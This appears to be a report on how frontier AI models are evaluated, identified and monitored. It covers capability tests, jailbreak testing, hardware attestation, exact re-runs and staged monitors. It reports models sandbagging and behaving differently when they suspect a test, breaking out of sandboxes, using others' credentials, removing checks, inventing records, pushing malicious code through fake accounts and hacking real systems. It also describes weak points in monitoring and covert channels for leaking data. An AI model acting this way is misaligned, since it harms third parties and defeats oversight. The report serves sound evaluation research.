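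The testers then build tasks. The cheapest are sets of questions, with the answers graded by another AI model against experts' marking schemes. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a piece of text hidden on another computer. Experts can also probe the model by hand. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. Nobody can safely test whether a model could help cause mass deaths, so many tasks are proxies, and the testers need evidence that success at the proxy corresponds to the real danger.

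Next, the testers try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They vary the prompts and settings, give the model extra training on similar tasks, connect it to tools, and write software that queries it repeatedly and processes its answers. They also have to get past its refusals, which hide what it could do. The tasks they practise on must differ from the ones they score, or the result will overstate the model's ability.

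Testers separately attack a model's safeguards, looking for a universal jailbreak, which is a general method for bypassing its safety rules. The UK government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) that the time AISI's testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Such a result measures how much effort a bypass takes and cannot show that none exists.

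The last step is to compare the results with a threshold. The American developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, and the model's *System Card* (2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the lower one, because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had not crossed the higher one, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

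Both thresholds are described in words, so someone has to decide which test scores match them. AISI aims to decide this before testing. A company that decides after testing can, even unintentionally, set the cutoff just above its own model's score.

Thorough testing takes time, and developers want to release their models, so AISI's pilot approach had three levels. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they found something worrying, testers spent a week or two on tailored elicitation and new attacks. Large jumps in ability could lead to several weeks of expert probing and uplift studies. This saves effort, but if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, testers won't examine it more thoroughly. AISI treats the risk of such misses as an open scientific question.

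### A worked example

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports the results of AISI's hardest test of hacking ability so far. The results came out after OpenAI had released the models, but testers could use the same method before a release.

The threat under evaluation was an AI system that breaks into a well-defended company network without human help. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network had separate corporate, management and research parts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Unlike in earlier simulations, AISI did not plant a way in.

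Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details. To succeed, it had to gain control of the research part of the network by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the models only this objective and switched off the safeguards meant to stop them from hacking.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
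| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved none | – | – |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which indicates reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do this only about one time in twenty.

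Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), drawing on AISI's report, lists several ways the network was easier to attack than a real one. The network had no security team to notice and respond to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

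Whether GPT-6.2 Astra is over the threshold depends on how the rule defines the danger. The model is over it if the danger is taking over a hardened network that nobody is monitoring. Zero Energy did not test whether the model can beat a capable security team, so we don't know whether it is over a threshold defined that way.

### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

A success proves an ability, provided the model used the ability that testers wanted to measure. Models sometimes cheat, so testers have to check how a model succeeded. AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. If it had got in and copied the answer, the score would have shown a success at a task it never solved, although the break-in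 would itself have been alarming evidence of hacking skill.

A failure shows only that these testers, with these methods, did not find the ability. How much it should reassure anyone depends on the tests' detection probability, *d*. Suppose an evaluator thinks beforehand that the model has the ability with probability *p*. If the tests never give a false positive, then after a failed search

*P*(able | not found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

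If there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has an ability, and a 90 per cent chance that an evaluation would detect it if present, failing to find it lowers the probability that the model has it to about 9 per cent. If the chance of detection is only 50 per cent, the probability falls to 33 per cent. The IAEA can calculate its chance of detection when it samples cans of plutonium, but an evaluator has to rely on judgement because they have no list of all the ways to draw an ability out of a model.

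Repeating the test helps with only part of this problem. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a success rate as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row, which would cost about $50,000 at $168 a run. That is affordable, but all 300 runs would use the same prompts and tools, so they would not show what the model could do with better ones.

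To get from "not found" to "below the threshold", the evaluator needs these premises:

- The tasks cover the important routes to harm, and success at them tracks the real danger.
- The testers drew out about as much ability as a determined user could.
- They made enough attempts and let each one run for long enough.
- The model did not underperform on purpose.
- The model will not gain important abilities after the test, from new training, new tools or better ways of using it.

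If the threshold is about what the model tends to do rather than what it can do, the evaluator must also assume that the model behaves the same way outside a test.

### Weak elicitation, short tests and later gains

In its early account, AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to get nearly as much out of a model as a well-motivated user could. It also found that a model's performance varied greatly between kinds of hacking task, so a low score on one kind was weak evidence of how the model would do on the others.

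Limits on tokens or time can produce a false "not found" even when the prompts and tools are good. In one series of hacking tests in spring 2026, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or part of one). Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this limit made models easier to compare but understated what they could do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million would have stopped that run about 3 per cent of the way through, and AISI would have recorded a failure even though the model solved the range every time. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures.

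A correct result can also go out of date quickly. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within about a month. The earlier version completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts and never solved a simulation of an industrial control system. The later version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved the control system simulation in 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A regulator relying on the first result would soon have underestimated what a model with the same name could do.

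A model can also become more capable after an evaluation without further training. The developer may connect it to web search, or outsiders may discover a better way to use it as it is. AISI recommends considering new tests after either kind of event. A safety margin below the threshold also helps, but nobody can be sure how large it should be when testers' forecasts can be as wrong as AISI's were for Zero Energy.

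### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluators call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings, says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to. AISI had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. These findings are as of the end of 2025 and predate all the models in the Zero Energy test, so they are weak evidence about models a year later.

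A company that wants to pass a test could instruct or train its model to do badly on questions about, say, biological weapons. Verification has to account for this as well as for models that underperform without being told or trained to. Extra training on the tested tasks may bring out the hidden ability, but it requires more access than an ordinary user has.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than the company believes.

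### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, mainly threatens tests of conduct. A model that can hack into a network will usually do so in a capability test, whether or not it believes the network is real. But in a test of conduct, a model may refrain from hacking only because it suspects it is being tested.

In some tests, models now very often suspect that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, includes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In 96 per cent of runs, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote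 in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

The 96 per cent figure covers every run in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, whether or not it was convinced or changed its behaviour. The figure would matter less if the model suspected a test just as often during real work, because its suspicion would then not distinguish tests from real use.

Anthropic has a measure closer to behaviour. Its auditing system examines the model's internal states in each test transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it did in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this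 changed the behaviour. The objection is good, because awareness in those transcripts could have concealed bad behaviour, exaggerated it, or done some of each.

In one experiment, testers edited the written reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model. When they removed passages in which it suspected a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses these figures to argue that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box test. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from the access it recommends, but because the testers changed the reasoning directly, the experiment is strong evidence that the suspicion changed o3's behaviour.

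OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite pattern in November 2026. They compared six models' scores on a test of respecting warnings with the models' behaviour in similar real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, mentions of being evaluated appeared in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases but only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones, so these mentions distinguished the two settings fairly well.

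Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' success rate depended heavily on what they took the test to be about. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent when they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

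An evaluator therefore cannot correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount for the model's awareness of being tested, so even a large improvement is hard to interpret. In scenarios where Anthropic had deliberately weakened the restrictions on its models, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area 39 per cent of the time, and Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1 per cent of the time. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The lower rate could come from better training, greater suspicion or both.

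During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about whether training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

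Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that evaluators should count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. When AISI's researchers replayed the July incident in simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The conclusion seems right, since a model that wrongly decides its victims are imaginary is dangerous. Given Hsu and Arnesen's results, though, the rate of bad behaviour in a test may be a poor estimate of the rate in real use.

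### More realistic tests, interpretability and tests during training

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having new models continue from the same point. For coding tasks, a second AI model imitates the responses of the original tools. This removes many of the artificial details that would reveal a test. But inconsistencies in the imitated responses can still reveal it, and OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. An imperfect test can still help compare models. In the Codex study, models that scored better in the test also tended to behave better in real use.

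Realism also conflicts with safety, as the July incident showed. The most convincing test environment is the real internet, where a misbehaving model can hurt people. When AISI later tested whether GPT-6 Astra would launch unauthorised attacks, it had AI models simulate everything that GPT-6 Astra encountered, so no real attack could occur. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model launched such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The simulated test found this problem before the model's public release.

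Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can reveal when a model suspects it is being tested but does not write this down. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases for Mythos Preview, and expressed awareness in 0.8 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

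This second experiment is more useful to a verifier than a count of suspicious runs, because it estimates how much the suspicion affects behaviour. If behaviour hardly changes when the testers suppress the patterns, a good test score becomes more credible. This result is not conclusive, since the testers may have found only some of the relevant patterns. The experiment also requires white-box access.

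Developers can also test models during training. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour during part of training and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause it. Repeated testing shows how a model changes, which a single test at the end cannot do. A sudden improvement in test scores just as the model starts to recognise tests, for example, would be a warning sign. But monitors can miss misbehaviour, and a model can also suspect during training that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests and training on metagaming, which is roughly a model's reasoning about how someone will assess it.

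OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors. They change a task, observe the model's response and try again, which should uncover more than a fixed set of tasks would. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones. But OpenAI runs these audits on its own models, so an outside verifier would have to repeat them or observe them closely before relying on a report that the auditors found nothing.

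### Whether release is the right moment

Developers usually use strong models inside the company before the public can. In a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026, AISI's leaders warned that companies increasingly do this for months, and that some models may never be released. Inc. Russia reports their concern that governments will learn what the models can do only after a long delay. An evaluation tied to release would happen only after those months of internal use, or not at all if the model is never released.

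AI models can cause harm before they are released. During internal testing, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident to show what outside evaluators miss when they mostly test models through external interfaces before release. The paper recommends continuous assessment, with public reports at least every quarter.

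Release deadlines can also lower the quality of an evaluation, because everyone involved has a reason to finish quickly when a product cannot launch without a completed safety report. A strict check at release could also encourage a company to keep its strongest model for internal use, where no check applies.

Release has practical advantages as a trigger for evaluation. It is a public event with a date, so a company cannot easily hide it or dispute whether it has happened. Evaluators have a particular model to test, and the company wants to release it, which gives a regulator leverage. Outside evaluators already work this way. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release.

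Internal use, unlike a release, has no clear beginning. Staff may try dozens of versions during training, and a full evaluation before each one would worsen the rush that critics object to. Companies would also resist disclosing unannounced products.

A regular schedule avoids some of these problems because no launch depends on the report. But a company may start using a stronger model the day after a report appears, and everyone then has to rely on tests of the previous model until the next report. AISI estimated in February 2026 that models' hacking capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about 1.6-fold per quarter, and newer models have exceeded that trend. Quarterly reports would need a generous safety margin, or an extra test whenever a model clearly exceeds its predecessors. In its early account, AISI suggested testing at such points, including during training. Anthropic's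 August risk report covers unreleased models and includes a review process before internal use.

The best time to test a model depends on the danger. Misuse by the public starts at release, and only then can testers attack the filters and other safeguards in the form customers will encounter. A model that might escape its restrictions or sabotage the company's work is dangerous as soon as staff connect it to the company's systems. A rule requiring only a release test for M would therefore be on time for public misuse but months late for escape or sabotage.

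## Checking that the model in use is the model that was tested

An evaluation of a model covers the copy that the testers had, in the configuration they used. Customers use other copies on other computers, often months later. Until someone shows that those copies match the tested one, a reassuring result is no evidence about the model that customers are using.

The model in use can differ from the tested one by accident. When other firms ran Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, some of their versions scored only 61 to 72 per cent on a rough measure of how closely their use of tools matched the original's. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug that had gone unnoticed for weeks. It had kept the company's service from choosing the most likely next words, so answers to English questions sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025)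 gives both cases as reasons to check what a service is running.

### What has to match

Comparing the weights is not enough, because M's behaviour also depends on what the company puts around them.

| Part | How a difference could make the test misleading |
|---|---|
| Weights | The company trains M further, or stores the weights less precisely to save money (quantisation) |
| System instructions, the standing text placed before each conversation | The tested version told M to refuse certain requests, and one customer's version does not |
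| Tools | The testers' copy had no web search, and the product has it |
| Filters | An engineer loosens a filter after the test |
| Compute allowed per answer | The product lets M work on a problem for much longer than the testers did |

The last row is easy to overlook, but a tight token limit can make a model fail a task it would otherwise complete, as with the Zero Energy test. Two services with identical weights but different token limits can therefore fall on opposite sides of a danger threshold.

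### Which updates need a new test

Suppose the company gives M a few days of extra training so that it stops refusing to help with harmless chemistry homework, and releases the result under the same name. The new weights differ from the tested ones. The testers will never catch up if every such update needs a full evaluation, but if no update needs one, the company can turn M into a different model over a series of updates.

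Existing rules describe only in general terms which changes to a model trigger new requirements. California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to the National Law Review. The European Union's code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, requires a full risk assessment before they release a new model or make a "significant update", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In practice, the developer is the first to judge whether an update is significant.

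The code also asks for lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. According to an article on a personal wiki, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code waives outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, and that judgement rests partly on benchmark scores. Those scores would be a poor guide to the chemistry update, because M's general scores might barely change even if it had also begun to answer questions about nerve agents.

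The computing power used for an update is also an unreliable guide to how much ability the model gained. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists modest extra training and more compute per answer among the ways a model can gain ability without crossing a training-compute threshold.

It makes more sense to match the new tests to the kind of change. For the chemistry update, testers could repeat all the tests of refusals and chemical weapons, run a quick set of automated tests on everything else, and start a full evaluation if any score moved by more than an agreed margin. If the model gained new tools or a larger compute allowance, testers would need to run new ability tests even if the weights were the same. If a filter were loosened, they would need to try new attacks on it. Testers should compare each update with the last fully tested version, because many small changes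 can add up. The company would also have to report every change, because otherwise it alone would decide which ones the verifier hears about.

### Fingerprints of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. With a sound modern function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Evaluators can therefore hash M's weights on the day of the test, and a verifier can later hash the weights on the company's servers and compare the two strings without learning anything about the weights. The parties can do the same for the system instructions, the filter software and the list of tools.

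Hashing takes little compute, and the software industry uses it widely. But a matching hash shows only that the company has the tested file, not that the chips serving customers have loaded it. A hash also can't measure how different two models are, so a trivial update and an entirely new model both fail to match. If the company serves a quantised version of M, that version needs its own test and hash.

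### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is meant to connect the hash to the running model. Ansari describes how it works on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its low-level control software carries a valid signature. It can then issue a signed report on its state, and a secure area in an ordinary processor verifies the report. If the report covered the hash of the loaded weights, a verifier could compare that hash with the one from the evaluation.

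The verifier has to trust the manufacturer, and to trust that the keys are still secret and that nobody has physically tampered with the chip. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack similar secure areas in Intel processors. Between rival states, trusting the manufacturer is the hardest part, since China and the United States each have little reason to accept a report signed by the other country's chip.

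Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who want to protect their data. In April 2026 Ansari judged that a version able to withstand a hostile government still needed research and development. Citing older studies, Ansari also reported that attestation did not yet cover work spread across several AI chips, which is how frontier models run, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would. Even a perfect report on M's weights would not show whether the filters on other servers were switched on.

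### Comparing outputs through the public interface

Outsiders can also test a service without the company's help by sending it prompts and comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks the service's answers by how probable they are under the trusted copy. The ranks spread out evenly if both are the same model, so bunching indicates a difference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead compares the service with a trusted online version and estimates which substitute model best explains any discrepancy.

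A discrepancy may be innocent. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest companies choose their own system instructions, software and degree of randomness, usually without documenting them. Because of those choices, a test that compares a service with a single reference set-up may wrongly indicate a different model.

The test can also miss a real substitution, especially if the company uses another model for only a small share of requests. If that share is 2 per cent, an auditor who sends 100 prompts has a 13 per cent chance of never reaching the substitute, and even one or two answers from it would hardly change the statistics. A company that can recognise an auditor's prompts may also treat them differently.

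Researchers can run these comparisons today on models whose weights are public. For a closed model such as M, they would need access to the copy the evaluators tested.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A verifier with more access can rerun a logged request on the tested model and check whether it gives the same answer. But an honest company can fail this test. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that gave one model the same input 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers.

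Re-running the same model on the same input can give a different answer because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up enormous numbers of multiplication results, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests the chip is handling together. The differences are usually too small to matter. But when two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer then differs too. *Hawkeye* (2026) concludes that a mismatch between the original and the re-run does not alone show that anything is wrong.

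Karvonen and colleagues tolerate small differences and measure their size. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *s*(*i*). To choose among them, the software adds a random number *g*(*i*), multiplied by a setting *T* called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

*z*(*i*) = *s*(*i*) + *T* × *g*(*i*).

The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the company discloses the seed, the verifier can reproduce them exactly. The verifier then feeds the logged question and answer through the trusted copy and calculates, at each position,

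gap = *z*(verifier's top token) − *z*(company's token).

The gap is zero if they agree, small if rounding has changed the outcome of a near-tie, and often large if the company used a different model. In honest runs, over 98 per cent of tokens agreed. By averaging over 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a heavily quantised model from the original almost perfectly. Subtler changes were harder to detect. On the largest of the three models tested, which had 30 billion parameters, a slight increase in temperature was difficult to separate from ordinary differences between chips.

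This method already works for public models. For closed models, someone with access to the weights has to run it, and the company has to disclose its seeds and its procedure for choosing tokens. A verifier stationed inside the company could in principle do this for M.

### Making the re-run exact

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that most of this variation isn't random at all. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, found that repeated runs agreed to the last bit if five things stayed the same:

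- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the company serves
- the way the company divides the model among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together at each step.

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and logging it means recording one extra number per step. The exceptions were a few models whose software added numbers in an order that varied between runs.

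The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how four types of NVIDIA chip round numbers. In one test on part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values without an error. So far the program handles only NVIDIA chips, and it covers running models but not training them. It does not yet cover the "mixture-of-experts" design that most frontier models use, although repeated runs of several such models on real chips matched exactly.

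Verifiers can afford to re-run only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the company's records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, then

*P*(detection) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching a company that misreports one record in a thousand, regardless of the total number of records. Cankaya estimates that a few dozen server processors could do this many checks a day for a large model. But as with the IAEA's cans of plutonium, sampling works best when the violation involves many items. If the company serves an untested version of M to one customer who makes a millionth of all requests, the verifier has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it with 3,200 checks, and would need about three million checks for a 95 per cent chance.

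### One record in a monitored data centre

Re-running a log is of little use if the company can leave things out of it or rewrite it later. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way to address this in agreements between rival states. Devices called network taps would copy all the traffic entering and leaving groups of AI chips, and the company would have to commit to that record before knowing which parts the verifier would examine.

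Suppose a customer asks M to correct a spreadsheet formula.

1. The question travels to the chips through a monitored cable, and M's answer comes back the same way. The tap hashes the passing data in blocks, without working out where this exchange begins or ends.
2. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier by optical fibre. A simple glass splitter gives the company the same signal, so it can confirm that nothing except hashes is leaving. Both sides keep the hashes.
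3. The company stores the traffic itself and records what each block contains. For this block it notes the request, the model, and details such as the software version and the number of requests processed together.
4. Months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including one from this exchange, and sends them over a one-way link to a sealed set of computers inside the company's data centre.
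5. The company must supply the matching traffic. The sealed computers hash it again. If the company has altered even one character, the hashes will differ.
6. The computers reconstruct the customer's question and run it through the declared model. A fast but untrusted chip can do the heavy work, because it never receives the answer it is supposed to reproduce.
7. If the answer matches, the computers check that the model is on the list of tested ones and that the use was permitted.
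8. At least three separate systems do all this, one trusted by the company's side, one by the verifier's and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if they agree, and it can be as short as a list of the hashes that passed.

The verifier never reads the customer's question or sees M's weights. Step 7 requires the hash list from the original evaluation, because without it the re-run would show only that the company had used the model it said it used, not that this was the model evaluated.

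If the company cannot produce traffic that matches the hash, it has failed the check outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the company may have lied about the model, logged the wrong software version or had a hardware fault. If the three systems disagree, one of them may be faulty or compromised. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases, but does not specify a procedure. This is a serious gap, because a state that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction has less reason to fear the check.

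The sealed computers must also be trustworthy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which uses similar re-runs to detect theft of a model, suggests using simple code and several checking servers run by separate teams. Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually replace the sealed computers. They would let the company prove that a model produced an answer without showing anyone the data, but they are still slow. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

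### How much of this exists

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the most detailed design for the tap. Their device would also standardise the traffic, for example by sending packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither side could hide messages in its timing or technical labels. They have not built it, but they ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. By their worst-case estimate, a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would send out about 8,000 times as much. They argue that commercial equipment already performs the individual steps at high speed, and that stock exchanges use similar taps to record trading. The device therefore looks buildable, but nobody has tested whether the complete system would withstand a determined attack.

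Their other figures are calculations too. Storing a year of outgoing traffic from those 100,000 chips would take about 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 large hard drives costing €22.5 million. They estimate this at less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost, and better data management could greatly reduce it.

Inexact re-runs are a bigger problem. If the verifier tolerates small differences in M's answers, a company could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, the company could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data centre with 200,000 chips in under three days. Exact re-runs would prevent most of this leakage, so the tap depends heavily on Cankaya's other work succeeding for frontier models.

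The design also assumes that data can enter or leave only through the monitored cables, which guards and inspectors would have to ensure. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that network taps, like security features inside chips, could probably be circumvented until research had advanced substantially.

A tap at the edge of a data centre records the traffic that crosses it, so an untested model that did most of its work inside and sent out only brief results would leave little to examine. To narrow this gap, Cankaya suggests checking what the chips hold in memory. The verifier would fill all the spare memory with random data and then demand pieces of it back at very short notice, which would leave no room for an undeclared model. Engineers have begun early experiments with wiping memory in this way, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's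 memory from its neighbour's.

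## What monitoring after release can and cannot detect

A verifier who has confirmed that the running model is M still does not know what M is doing or what people are doing with it. Runtime monitoring can show both, as well as how often something happens in real use, which tests before release cannot show. For example, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* notes that OpenAI's AI auditors can uncover problems but cannot show how common they are in real work.

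### What a company can watch

The most familiar target of monitoring is misuse by customers. A monitor scans requests and answers for signs of, say, someone collecting instructions for a nerve agent. Intent is hard to judge because a student may ask the same question as someone planning a poisoning.

When M works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task, the company can also monitor the model itself. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor usually has a log of M's commands, and may also have M's chain of thought, the reasoning M wrote before giving those commands.

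The company's own staff use agents too, often with fewer restrictions than customers face and with access to model weights and training systems. METR, a non-profit evaluator, studied this internal use at several developers. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

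Finally, people outside the monitoring system report incidents. A hacked company may trace the attack to an AI agent, or an employee may notice something odd. These reports are few and often late, but they can reveal what the monitor missed. If staff independently notice 20 incidents and the monitor had flagged 16 of them, the monitor probably catches about 80 per cent of incidents of that kind. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported that its monitors do better than its employees at raising concerns. This is encouraging, but it gives little information about misbehaviour that both would overlook.

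### From classifier to human decision

Reading everything with the best available model would cost too much, so developers usually monitor in stages. Suppose a customer asks M about making a pesticide.

1. A small, cheap classifier scores the conversation and flags it, because some pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents.
2. A stronger model reads the whole conversation and judges whether the suspicion holds up.
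3. If it does, a person reads the conversation or a summary of it.
4. That person, or someone more senior, decides whether to do nothing, close the account, tighten a filter or report the case to the authorities.

Some monitors check an action before it happens and can block it, while others review it afterwards. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026), which summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both review their internal coding agents after a session ends. OpenAI's review arrives about 30 minutes later, and people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. By the time of the review, someone may already have accepted the agent's code, so the review can help repair damage but not prevent it.

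The later stages can also lose what the first one found. Charnock and colleagues point out that a filter may discard a flagged case before anyone reads it. Anthropic says that it has not extensively evaluated the summaries and human review in its own chain, and that it sometimes changes filters without measuring whether more violations go undetected. Help Net Security reports that human reviewers tend to accept the explanation an agent submits with its work of what it did and why.

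### One real alarm in ten thousand

Suppose a company handles a billion conversations, of which 100 are violations. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000.

Only about one alarm in 10,500 is real, so no company could act on the alarms without further checks, even though the monitor seems excellent. Closing a million innocent accounts to stop 95 guilty ones would be absurd. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about one innocent conversation in ten million.

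A second stage reduces the number of flagged conversations that people have to read. If a stronger model passes on 90 per cent of the real violations it receives and only 0.1 per cent of the innocent conversations, about 1,085 cases remain. People can read that many, but at thirty a week it would take them about eight months. The two stages together miss 14.5 violations on average, compared with 5 for the first stage alone.

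| | Violations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 95 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| With a second stage that keeps 0.1% of false alarms | 85.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
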